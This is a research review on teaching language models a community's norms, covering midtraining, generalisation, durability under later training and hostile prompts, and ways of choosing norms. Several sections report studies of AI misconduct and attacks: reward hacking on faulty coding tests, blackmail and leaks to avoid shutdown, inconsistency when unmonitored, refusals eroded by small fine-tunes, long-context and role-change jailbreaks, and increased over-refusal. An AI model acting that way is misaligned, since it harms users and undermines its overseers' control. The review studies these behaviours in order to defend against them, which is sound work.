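| Li and colleagues | A spec and its reasons | Conversations that follow the spec | Large |
| Kutasov and colleagues | A constitution, and stories about AIs that behave well | General chats in the basic experiments | Large |
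| Google DeepMind | Gemini displaying chosen traits | Ordinary chats, with or without chats that display the traits | Positive in most tests |
| Tice and colleagues | AIs choosing between good and bad actions | General fine-tuning and DPO, with some safety examples | Large, but only in multiple-choice tests |
| OpenAI | A subset of the documents from Tice and colleagues | Reasoning tasks without safety training | Small or none |

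One explanation is that OpenAI's later training contained no examples of the desired behaviour for the documents to build on. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that midtraining did much less by itself. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues saw a large improvement after fine-tuning on general chats.

The content of the documents may matter more. Tice and colleagues' documents describe an AI choosing one of two actions in a fictional scenario and why it avoided the other. Anthropic's describe a whole character and the principles behind it, which gives a model more to apply in a new situation. OpenAI says it did not test documents about a model's spec, so its result does not directly contradict the work on specs.

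The reasoning training itself may also be a cause. The five studies changed too many things at once to separate these explanations, but an experiment with an invented charter separates some of them.

### An invented charter

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) wrote a seven-clause charter for a fictional world of trading ships. A model acting as dispatcher chooses which of five crews to send on a trading run, and can pick the cheapest crew or one that satisfies the charter. Because the world is fictional, the model cannot have learned the charter's rules in pretraining, which makes the charter a useful stand-in for the code of a small group with unusual norms.

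The experiment reproduced the cheese result in a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, when the training examples were ambiguous. The researchers trained one copy on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

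The effect of midtraining depended heavily on the type of later training. In a smaller model, midtraining on the charter raised the rate of following it by 34% when the next stage was supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8% when the next stage was reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Some models that did reason in writing quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway. These results support the idea that reinforcement learning contributed to OpenAI's negative result, although OpenAI used different tasks.

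#### A few conflicting examples

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The share of choices that followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%.

The 164 examples were a tiny part of the data, but they were the only ones on which the motives disagreed, and all of them favoured profit. In a Bayesian model, examples that fit both motives equally well don't change the odds between them. Suppose midtraining had made the charter a million times more likely than profit, and each conflicting example was nine times more likely under profit. Seven conflicting examples would then be enough to make profit the more likely motive, because 9⁷ is about 4.8 million.

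When the researchers asked about the charter in ordinary chat, the model trained on the conflicting examples discussed and endorsed it about as often as before. Members who only asked their chatbot about the group's rules would not notice that its behaviour had changed.

#### Clauses without examples

In another experiment, every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but the examples covered only five of its seven clauses. Models learned those five equally well with and without midtraining. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with midtraining and 19% without it. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. So midtraining on text about the clauses helped, but the models still broke those two about half the time or more.

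Some of that benefit came from examples in the midtraining documents. When the researchers replaced the documents that showed these two clauses in action with general descriptions of the clauses, both models improved less.

They found a worse problem with an invented programming language called Python 4, whose rules include ending every line with two semicolons. They midtrained models on documents about the language, then fine-tuned them on code that used only half of the special rules being tested. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed the other half less often. Perhaps they learned from the examples that those rules didn't matter.

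These results come from two artificial settings, and the team ran most versions of the experiment only once. Midtraining also seems sensitive to details of the set-up. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used midtraining to limit the spread of bad behaviour in a model with 120 billion parameters, but the effect did not hold reliably in related models with 30 billion and 550 billion.

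### Which norms spread to which

Training can carry over widely without midtraining documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model with reinforcement learning, using conversations that reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction for 5% of the data. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests that differed from the training data, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

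In a narrower version, the extra conversations were all about health, yet the model also improved on tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. This is encouraging for a group that wants its model to be honest on every subject, but it could be a problem for a norm that should apply only to some subjects. For example, a support group's caution about numbers would be unhelpful if a member asked for help with a household budget.

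#### Predicting the effects of one value on others

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested whether developers can predict these side effects. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four open models on single values, using either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. An AI judge then scored how well each copy followed the other values in situations where two values conflicted. If training on one value increased a model's adherence to another, the effect was:

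(adherence after training − adherence before) / (1 − adherence before)

If training a model to be patient raises its adherence to honesty from 60% to 70%, the effect is 0.25, because training closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. If adherence falls, the formula divides the change by the original level instead, so a drop from 60% to 30% gives −0.5.

The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted these effects. Its correlation with the effect of one value on the other was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. Comparing the model's internal activity when it applied each value gave the best predictions, with a moderate correlation of 0.45. Members probably can't tell from reading their code which norms will strengthen or weaken each other in training.

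The researchers also trained 64 models, each on a set of six values. Models whose values were more similar to one another by the internal measure tended to follow them better after an earlier reply in the conversation had violated them (correlation of 0.43). A code of closely related norms may therefore be easier to teach than a miscellaneous list.

Training a model toward a desirable value can have harmful side effects. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice. A support group that trains a model to be warm would need to check that it still challenges dangerous beliefs about food.

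#### Matching a population's answers

A group may instead want its model to reproduce the spread of members' opinions (the distributional aim). Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small Llama model to match how Americans answered survey questions about politics, religion and culture. Jo measured the gap between the model's answers and the public's with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move between answers, and how far, to make the two distributions match. The average distance was 0.22 for the original model and 0.13 for the trained one on questions it had not seen.

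More than half of this gain may have little to do with learning Americans' opinions. Jo also tried a single adjustment to the original model's confidence across all questions, and this alone reduced the average distance to 0.17.

Jo then trained models on one topic and tested them on others. Nearly every combination improved, and some of the largest gains were between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions. The small gains between less related topics could again partly reflect a change in confidence.

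Training on a population's answers also had side effects. After Jo trained the model on responses from the game show *Family Feud*, it cut off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines. These problems might be milder in larger models, but a group that trains on short survey answers should check that its chatbot can still hold a conversation.

### Applying the results to a community's code

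Most of these experiments used values chosen by developers or researchers, so applying the results to a community's code is an inference. Community norms could be harder to teach, because pretraining data contains many discussions of honesty but perhaps none of a particular forum's customs. A rule against calorie counts is probably somewhere in between, since other recovery groups may have written about similar rules.

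The easiest improvement would be to add a reason to each rule. Many forum rules are a single sentence, and moderators could explain most of them in another sentence or two. A group could then have a language model write example answers that use these reasons. For most groups, fine-tuning on these answers seems a better first step than midtraining, which requires access to a model's weights and took Google DeepMind's specialists weeks to get working.

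Every clause in a group's code should have its own examples, including some where the clause doesn't apply. Alignment Studio already generates scenarios for each policy. A group that can't cover its whole code could start with the clauses that matter most for safety, since models may follow clauses without examples only about half the time.

Combining a code with the community's own posts is riskier. Suppose the support group trains a model on its rules and then on 8,000 popular replies, 160 of which mention calories because moderators missed them. If the other replies answer questions where nobody would mention calories, those 160 could outweigh the written rule against mentioning them. The group could find and delete the 160 replies, and add others in which a member asks for a number and someone kindly declines to give one. Adding good examples without removing the bad ones may not be enough,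 because when Baines and colleagues included equal numbers of examples for the charter and for profit, both motives weakened.

The group would also need test questions unlike any in its training data. For example, members could ask the model for a helpline's number, or how many steps a day would "make up for" a meal. The second question doesn't mention calories but raises the same concern. Members should judge the model's answers, because a model that can state the rule may still break it.

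## Whether trained norms survive later training and hostile prompts

Even if the support group's model keeps its rule on calorie figures in situations its training never covered, the rule could still fail later. The group might weaken it by accident while training the model on something harmless, such as answering questions about meeting times. A user might write a prompt to push the model off the rule, perhaps by insisting that the model is really a fitness coach. The rule might also conflict with a task. If a member asks the model to fill in a gym registration form that requires a daily calorie target, the model would fail the task by leaving that field blank.

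Later training, hostile prompts and tasks that conflict with a norm are separate tests, and a model can pass one and fail another. Later training changes the model's weights, often without any examples that bear on the norm. A hostile prompt leaves the weights unchanged and alters the text the model responds to. A task can conflict with the norm without an attacker, when following the norm would interfere with something else the model has learned to do, usually being helpful.

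Good results in ordinary conversations are a poor guide to any of the three. Suppose model A follows a rule 99% of the time and model B follows it 99.99% of the time. An evaluator probably couldn't tell them apart with a hundred test questions. But if a hostile prompt divides the odds of following the rule by 1,000, model A will follow it 9% of the time and model B 91%.

### The stage that sets a model's values

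How much later training matters seems to depend on the kind of training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. They took 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from the PRISM conversations. At regular intervals, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

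Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly, although neither dataset was designed to teach values. One, WildChat, contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to stay neutral. After training on it, a small Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and almost all of this change came in the first tenth of training. When trained instead on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, the same model became 15 points more likely to give a supportive answer.

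Preference training had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues tried PPO (the algorithm used in RLHF), DPO and a simpler relative of DPO called SimPO, and describe the resulting changes as minimal. That slightly understates them, since PPO raised support on climate change by 20 points and SimPO raised it by 27. But most changes were smaller, probably because the better and worse answers in the two popular preference datasets they used mostly differ in style and seldom take opposite positions. When the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts with answers on opposite sides, DPO moved the models a good deal, especially towards positions they already favoured. PPO still barely moved them, probably because it penalises drifting from the SFT model.

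Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in much larger models. The researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On most safety tests, the resulting models scored very close to the finished products, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers do not claim the same of other companies' models, and another developer's reinforcement learning might well have a larger effect.

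A norm that a group teaches through supervised fine-tuning has a fair chance of surviving a later round of general preference training, because few of the preference pairs will involve the norm. A later round of supervised fine-tuning is probably a greater risk to the norm.

Of the studies here, *Value Drifts* also comes closest to a comparison with RLHF. None of them teaches a community's norms to one model through RLHF and to another by a different method, then tests which model keeps them longer. These studies therefore don't provide good evidence about whether community norms last longer when taught through RLHF or through an alternative.

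### Harmless training that wears a value away

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested how ordinary later training affects a value that a model has already been trained on. They chose compassion for animals because developers rarely train for it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports that present concern for animal welfare as normal and sensible, and a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both on ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals. An AI judge scored the models' answers to 26 questions about topics such as farming and wildlife management.

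| | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before ordinary training | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 ordinary examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 ordinary examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, and it was gone after 5,000 examples. A commercial developer would use far more than that.

The comparison between documents and answers is uneven because the copy trained on documents learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, while the copy trained on answers learned from only 0.19 million. The lower rows are also hard to interpret. Both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, even though the new data was not about animals. In another experiment, a model trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8%, so a score of about 50% may have little to do with the training on animals.

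The kind of later training also mattered in a separate experiment, where supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the models' compassion scores but reinforcement learning with a general reward model did not. Models trained on the animal documents also became more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned. This side effect was more durable than the main one, and the models kept a significant advantage on that measure after supervised fine-tuning.

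These results conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, whose models kept much of their improvement through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the difference, since they gave their documents to models already trained as assistants. Tice and colleagues also cite research in which models drifted back towards tendencies from pretraining when they were trained further. If this pattern is general, norms that go against most of the internet are at the greatest risk. The support group's rule may be one of these norms, because web pages about dieting are full of calorie figures.

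#### Losing refusals after 100 examples

Models can lose trained norms very quickly. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took SFT- and DPO-trained models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the model then complied with 85.7% of harmful requests, while its accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Choosing examples that, by a standard measure, conflicted least with the safety training did not help, since random examples did about as much damage.

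The models could still recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues measured the signals for refusing and for complying at each layer of a model. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew faster and outweighed it. This would explain why a few safety examples were enough to restore the refusals. Training through an adapter also reduced the damage, but less so as the amount of new data grew.

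The experiment tested refusals to help with crimes and did not include any community's norms, so its results may not carry over to a rule such as leaving out calorie figures. But the support group could easily copy the repair by keeping a few hundred of its own examples, mixing them into every later round of training, and retesting the rule after each round.

### Models that state a belief and generalise badly

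Asking the model about the rule would not be an adequate test. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a model whose statements all stayed consistent with a belief it had been taught, but which still responded to later training in the wrong way.

Jose and Stastny studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, for example by passing a program's tests without solving the problem. Earlier research had found that models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. A developer can prevent this spread by telling the model in its training prompts that this kind of cheating is acceptable there. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether documents could prevent it in advance, which would help when a developer doesn't control the later training.

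Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model appeared to accept this. It spoke favourably of reward hacking when asked directly, applied the idea to related tasks, and held to it more often than the original model when the researchers argued against it. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, and it learned to cheat almost every time.

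The documents did not prevent the wider bad behaviour and seem to have made it worse. On a combined measure of misbehaviour, where higher is worse, training runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs that learned to cheat without them. The idea was sound, because the instruction in the training prompt did work.

In another experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents saying that models that reward hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, the model used this kind of moral reasoning much more often. They conclude that documents can add an association the model lacks but, at this scale, do not easily override one from pretraining. This is a reasonable reading of four or five runs per condition with one model, though much larger sets of documents might do better.

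By this reasoning, a forum's custom for greeting newcomers should be fairly easy to add, because it contradicts nothing the model has learned. It is less clear how easily the rule on calorie figures could be added. A model has probably learned to associate precise numbers with good dietary advice, and training on documents might teach it to recite the rule without weakening that association. If the group later trained the model on general health questions, it could start giving calorie figures again.

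### Training a character that users can't easily switch off

A group that can't prevent hostile prompts can try to make its norms the model's default. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for a humorous character. The researchers wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a malicious one, and trained small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma on each.

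The method first has a larger model answer a set of questions with the constitution in its prompt. The small model answers the same questions without the constitution, and DPO trains it to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. The small model then writes more training data about itself. It responds 1,000 times to each of ten requests, such as one for a biography describing its beliefs and values, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts teaches the small model details of the character that the constitution leaves out. Both rounds of training use LoRA adapters, which the researchers merge at the end.

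The researchers compared the trained models with two methods that require less compute. The first puts instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. The second, activation steering, adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it writes. The researchers took 500 ordinary prompts and added instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters each answer came from.

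With only a system prompt, the models often fell back into the voice of a standard assistant. Steering was much more robust than prompting for Llama and Gemma but worked poorly for Qwen. The trained models were the easiest to recognise on average, and an AI judge found their answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78 to 94% of comparisons. They also recovered well when the original model wrote the first answer and the user asked for more. The classifier's F1 score for their replies was between 0.86 and 0.95, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for models that had been through only the DPO stage.

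These results support training over prompting, but the main test is easier for a trained model than it looks. One of the added instructions asked for an answer true to the model's "real identity". If training has made sarcasm the default, a sarcastic answer obeys that instruction. The test usefully shows that the default changed, but it doesn't cover attacks in which a user argues that the support group's rule is wrong.

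The classifier also detected manner more than content. Every character the researchers show answering a question about buying steroids refused to help, each in its own style. Community norms are often about content, and a model could keep a warm, recognisable voice while still recommending 1,200 calories. Maiya and colleagues' main tests did not include further training either. The models mostly kept their general abilities, though Qwen's score on a test of truthfulness fell by about seven points even with the two most benevolent characters.

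### Long conversations and persistent users

A system prompt may also lose its effect as a conversation gets longer. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, had Claude write about 18,000 documents, a mixture of advice and fiction, based on Anthropic's constitution. Claude wrote a similar number based on a handbook about careful work that contained nothing about values. The researchers trained one adapter on each set and subtracted the second from the first:

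adapted weights = W + α × (B₁A₁ − B₂A₂)

The subtraction removes what both sets of documents teach, such as their format, and should leave mainly the values. A developer can raise the strength, α, when a conversation looks suspicious.

Lowet and Kurzeja then tried several known methods of getting a model to produce harmful content. When the hostile request came soon after the system prompt, a prompt about safety worked about as well as the adapter. When the researchers inserted long passages from old books between the two, the prompt became less effective, and eventually the model did worse than one with no system prompt. The adapter kept working because it acts on every token. When attackers changed their approach over several turns, the subtracted adapters blocked about 30 percentage points more attempts than the undefended model. None of the training documents contained a harmful request.

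The adapters also raised the model's refusal rate for harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points in tests designed to provoke such refusals, and made it somewhat worse at coding and using tools. In the support group, the model might refuse to discuss a birthday cake. The model tested had 4 billion parameters, and the effects in three other small models were generally weaker and less consistent. The attacks were designed to elicit dangerous content, not to make the model break a group's customs. Still, a conversation with someone in distress can be long, and the model may follow a rule less reliably as the conversation goes on if the rule appears only in the opening prompt.

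Reinforcement learning can also make good behaviour harder to dislodge. Jagadeesh and colleagues began their test questions with instructions meant to steer models towards harmful behaviour. The instructions had less effect on a model rewarded for traits such as truthfulness than on one trained with the same amount of computing power but without those rewards. The researchers report that the improvements also held up better under fine-tuning on harmful data. Nearly everyone endorses traits like truthfulness, so a norm specific to one forum might not hold as well.

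### Dobby, a model trained to be loyal

The company Sentient has built models to retain a community's values. In *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025), Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath describe Dobby, a family of Llama models that Sentient fine-tuned to favour personal freedom and cryptocurrency. All three work for Sentient, which plans to track and charge for the use of such models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the approach works.

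Someone who has the model's weights can fine-tune it towards other values, and someone who can only send it messages can try to write prompts that make it violate its trained norms.

Oh and colleagues propose a financial deterrent to fine-tuning, and they concede that technical protections have had little success. An operator who wants the model signs an agreement and puts down a deposit. The model contains thousands of hidden fingerprints, each a secret question with an answer that other models are unlikely to give. If a chatbot gives one of these answers and has abandoned the community's values, its operator loses the deposit. The deposit can't deter people who haven't signed an agreement, and Sentient has posted Dobby's weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

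One proposed defense against hostile messages is adversarial training. An AI judge scores how far the model's answers depart from the community's values. The developer uses these scores to find prompts that weaken the model's commitment to those values, then trains the model to keep that commitment when it receives such prompts.

The measured results concern only the fingerprints, about 4,000 of which survived further fine-tuning, compared with fewer than 100 under an older method. This would help a community prove that a chatbot runs on its model, but a fingerprint can survive even if further training removes the values. Oh and colleagues give no figures for resistance to hostile prompts. Sentient's model card, *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B*, claims that Dobby holds its positions significantly better than the original Llama. The company designed the test itself, and the card reports no independent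 check of it.

The card also shows the drawbacks of this loyalty. When a user asked for the opening of a lecture on why cryptocurrency is worthless, Dobby defended cryptocurrency, whereas GPT-4o wrote the opening. Dobby scored 85% on a standard test of following instructions, compared with 93% for the original Llama. An equally rigid model for a support group might refuse to help a member write a proposal to change the rules.

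### When keeping a norm is costly

Blackmail scenarios are the usual way to test whether a model keeps its values when doing so is to its disadvantage. One large experiment used such a scenario and also tested whether values survived later training. The researchers had Claude write 394 million tokens of documents about 40 values from Anthropic's constitution, then used them to midtrain copies of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model. They trained some copies on documents with explicit reasoning, others on the same documents without it, and a control model on ordinary text only. They tested every copy after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics.

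Some of the benefit lasted. The midtrained models outperformed the control at all three stages on questions about the trained values and on unfamiliar safety questions. Their rate of blackmail was 18.5 percentage points lower than the control's after midtraining and 17.5 points lower at the end, although supervised fine-tuning made every model more likely to blackmail.

Three other benefits disappeared after supervised fine-tuning. Immediately after midtraining, the models had done better than the control when a user pressured them over two turns and when two values conflicted. They had also behaved more consistently whether or not their prompt suggested that someone was monitoring them.

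The researchers suggest that midtraining mainly changes what a model does by default, and that resisting pressure during a conversation takes more. This explanation fits only some of the results, because a model that could gain from blackmail is under pressure too. The later training they used was tiny by commercial standards and did not include DPO. They did not try teaching the same content with supervised fine-tuning, which might have worked as well. But the experiment shows that a group can't infer one kind of durability from another, even within a single model.

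Adapters can also help models follow norms when breaking them would serve a goal. Lowet and Kurzeja gave their models simulated access to email and a chance to leak embarrassing information to complete a task or avoid a shutdown. The constitutional adapters almost eliminated the leaks, and midtraining on a model spec had also reduced harmful actions in similar tests. A system prompt summarising the constitution reduced leaks less than the adapters did, but more than a prompt about safety alone.

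A support group's model will rarely have a reason to blackmail anyone. Its norms are more likely to be tested when following them would disappoint someone, such as an upset member who begs for a number. Training on users' ratings could make these cases harder, because Kirk and colleagues found that it made their models more sycophantic. The group could write a few dozen such conversations and test the model on them after every update. Some should be long, with the member bringing up the gym's registration form only after asking for a number several times and being refused.

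## Whose norms the model ends up with

If training can make a support group's model keep following a good rule despite updates and hostile prompts, it can do the same for a bad rule. A group therefore needs to know whose judgement shaped the rules before it trains a model to keep following them.

### Who is heard under each approach

Every source of norms gives some people more influence than others.

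| Source of the norms | Who has the most influence | Who is easily left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hired raters | The vendor's recruits and the staff who write their instructions | Members of the group, unless the developer recruits them |
| A written code | The people who drafted it and those who can amend it | Newer members, and anyone whose customs nobody wrote down |
| A consultation | The people who take part, and the organisers who filter and reword proposals | People who weren't invited or had no time |
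| Posts and votes | The most active members and the moderators | Members who only read, and those who have left |

Even a careful consultation depends on its organisers' choices. The consultation of 1,002 Americans excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, and the Swiss survey asked residents only about finished articles.

Posts and votes can represent members very unequally, although they seem more democratic because nobody selects the participants. Suppose the eating disorder support group has 300 members. Ten of them write 30 replies a month each, 190 write one each and 100 only read. The ten most active members, about 3% of the group, then write 61% of the replies. If a developer used at most three replies a month from each member, the ten members' share would fall to 14%. A limit would not help the 100 who only read, and they may include the newest and most frightened members. Gerard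 and Volkova point out that silent readers and former members add nothing to a community's acceptance signals, though a model trained on those signals still affects them. They also warn that people could manipulate the signals by coordinating their votes.

### Group-aware consensus

A consultation has to turn many votes into a short list of principles, and choosing them by simple majority would let the largest faction decide everything. Polis, the site where the Americans voted on their model's constitution, has a measure called group-aware consensus that favours statements with support in every faction. CIP uses the same measure in its tool for community constitutions.

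Polis first places participants on a map so that people who vote alike are close together, then divides the map into opinion groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how to score a statement by multiplying one fraction for each group:

score = product over all groups of (agreeing votes + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 make the fraction one half for a group with no votes, and prevent division by zero.

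Suppose 100 members of the support group vote on two proposals, and Polis divides them into groups of 80 and 20. The people in the smaller group have had bad experiences in hospital. Proposal A would have the chatbot always urge members to see a doctor. Proposal B would have it first ask what help they have already tried.

| | Agree, of 80 | Agree, of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
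| Proposal A | 72 | 4 | 76% | 73/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20 |
| Proposal B | 60 | 15 | 75% | 61/82 × 16/22 ≈ 0.54 |

A simple count narrowly favours A, but group-aware consensus clearly favours B because three-quarters of both groups support it.

The formula is meant to prevent a tyranny of the majority by letting even a small group block a statement, but it gives the same power to a minority with harmful aims. Suppose the 20 had instead joined to swap weight loss tips. If they all oppose the rule against calorie figures and the other 80 all support it, the rule scores about 0.04 and probably fails. Someone still has to decide whether a minority's objection deserves a veto.

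The score also depends on how the software divides people into groups. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) applied the score to data from the 2007 French presidential election in which voters could approve of several candidates. The centrist François Bayrou had the approval of 47% of voters but ranked 11th out of 12 on the score because of how the software had grouped the voters.

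Missing votes make the ranking less reliable. Most participants on Polis vote on only some of the statements, and the median conversation in one public collection contains 15.5% of the possible votes. When Blair and colleagues hid votes from the French data in a way that imitated Polis, the rankings with the fewest votes tended to run opposite to the ranking from the complete data. Blair and colleagues propose measures that don't rely on a single division of the voters. To score a statement, these measures split the voters by their opinion of another statement, check how much support the first statement has on both sides, and average the results over all the other statements. A support group could avoid much of the problem by asking everyone to vote on every proposal, which is practical with only 30 proposals.

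Equal rates of support across groups don't always produce the highest score, either. Suppose 60 people support a statement, in groups of 70 and 30. Ignoring the added 1 and 2, the score is 0.36 if 60% of each group supports it. The score is 0.43 if 30 people in each group support it, even though most of the larger group does not.

#### Whether consensus favours vague principles

Klingefjord and colleagues object that consultations on Polis tend to produce vague principles, such as choosing the response with the most good qualities. Vagueness might help a statement win, since each faction can read its own view into it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this on two large public discussions. They had language models invent test cases and then judge, as different stakeholders, whether each statement permitted each case. They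 scored a statement as more ambiguous the more these simulated stakeholders disagreed.

More ambiguous statements did not attract broader support, though this evidence is preliminary because the stakeholders were simulated. It answers only part of the objection, since the winning statements could still be too vague to guide a model. Dong and colleagues also cite research in which different interpreters of the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time. Whoever applies a principle, including an AI judge, therefore has considerable influence over what it means in practice.

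A list of widely supported statements also leaves out whatever divides the group. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that people may wrongly take such statements to represent the whole group.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues propose asking people which values are wiser, instead of looking for the ones with the broadest support. In their trial, a chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans about how a model should respond to one of three difficult requests. One request came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked participants what they would pay attention to, and asked further questions if they replied with a slogan. It then summarised each person's answer on a "values card". One criterion on these cards was whether the model could help the girl find people with more life experience.

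Participants then read short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result, called a moral graph, contained 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that ranks highly. If people consider B wiser than A and C wiser than B, the judgements in favour of B also count towards C's ranking.

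This could give experienced people more influence without anyone choosing the experts. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ranking as the researchers added more participants' judgements, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. In the support group, a value held by members with years of recovery behind them might rise in the same way, though this evidence comes from one value in one scenario.

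Participants liked the process. When the researchers showed them their value's position in the graph, 89% considered it fair. The process also scored higher than Polis consultations with similar samples on every question about legitimacy.

However, GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may be due to persuasive writing, as the researchers acknowledge. Showing other participants equally persuasive stories in which people move in the opposite direction could test this. Klingefjord and colleagues also did not evaluate a model trained on the graph, so their results are about whether people trust the process, and it remains unclear whether they would like the resulting model.

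### Grounded Constitutional AI

Each participant spent about 15 minutes on the moral graph. Grounded Constitutional AI, the method in *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), instead uses reasons and values that people have already written down, drawn from two kinds of text.

The first kind of text is raters' explanations of why they preferred one answer to another. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and the rater prefers the longer of two replies, explaining that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might think the rater wanted more detail. The second kind comes from the PRISM survey, in which participants described how AI should behave in general before they talked to any models.

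A language model rewrites these texts as principles, software groups similar principles together, and a language model summarises each group. For the PRISM statements, the researchers chose a grouping method designed to keep different segments of participants represented. The final constitution contained five principles from each source.

The researchers compared the grounded constitution with one that Inverse Constitutional AI had inferred from raters' choices alone. Of 51 people recruited through Prolific, 41 preferred the grounded constitution for their own use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. But when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the grounded principles had no advantage.

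Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. The grounded constitution probably did better partly because it covered safety and fairness. The other constitution came only from comparisons of mostly ordinary answers, in which these rarely matter. All 70 written comments from participants that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution. Its advantage may therefore come mainly from the PRISM statements, and the experiment does not show how much the raters' reasons helped.

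The difference also affected behaviour. The researchers trained a small Mistral model on each constitution and gave both models 100 hostile prompts. They judged that 11% of the grounded model's answers contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% of the other model's.

A popular constitution isn't necessarily legitimate, and Bell and colleagues describe theirs as only a candidate that the people affected should discuss and ratify. A support group could gather members' reasons with little effort by asking them to add a sentence of explanation whenever they choose between two answers. It could then let all members, including those who never post, vote on the resulting principles.

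### Living constitutions

Some disagreements will remain after any vote. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose recording them in the constitution itself. They have national language models in mind, with Denmark as their example, but a forum could use the same three labels:

- **Settled:** people agree after discussion, with no serious objections. The support group might settle on never praising weight loss.
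- **Contested:** a disagreement persists, and the constitution records a main version and one or more minority versions. Members might disagree about whether the chatbot may repeat a meal plan from someone's own dietitian.
- **Underdetermined:** the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open until someone applies it. For example, the privacy law that governs a conversation may depend on where the member lives.

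Anyone who proposes labeling a provision contested must show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, belongs to an identifiable section of the community rather than a few individuals, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. These requirements are meant to keep the label from being used to avoid hard decisions. The minority version has the same standing as the main one, and the same people draft both so that the minority's text is written equally well. A model could respond to a contested provision by presenting both positions, using the main version unless the setting calls for the other, or referring the question to a person.

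This record would also help members notice if the same part of the group always ends up with the minority version, which may be a sign that others have taken control of the process.

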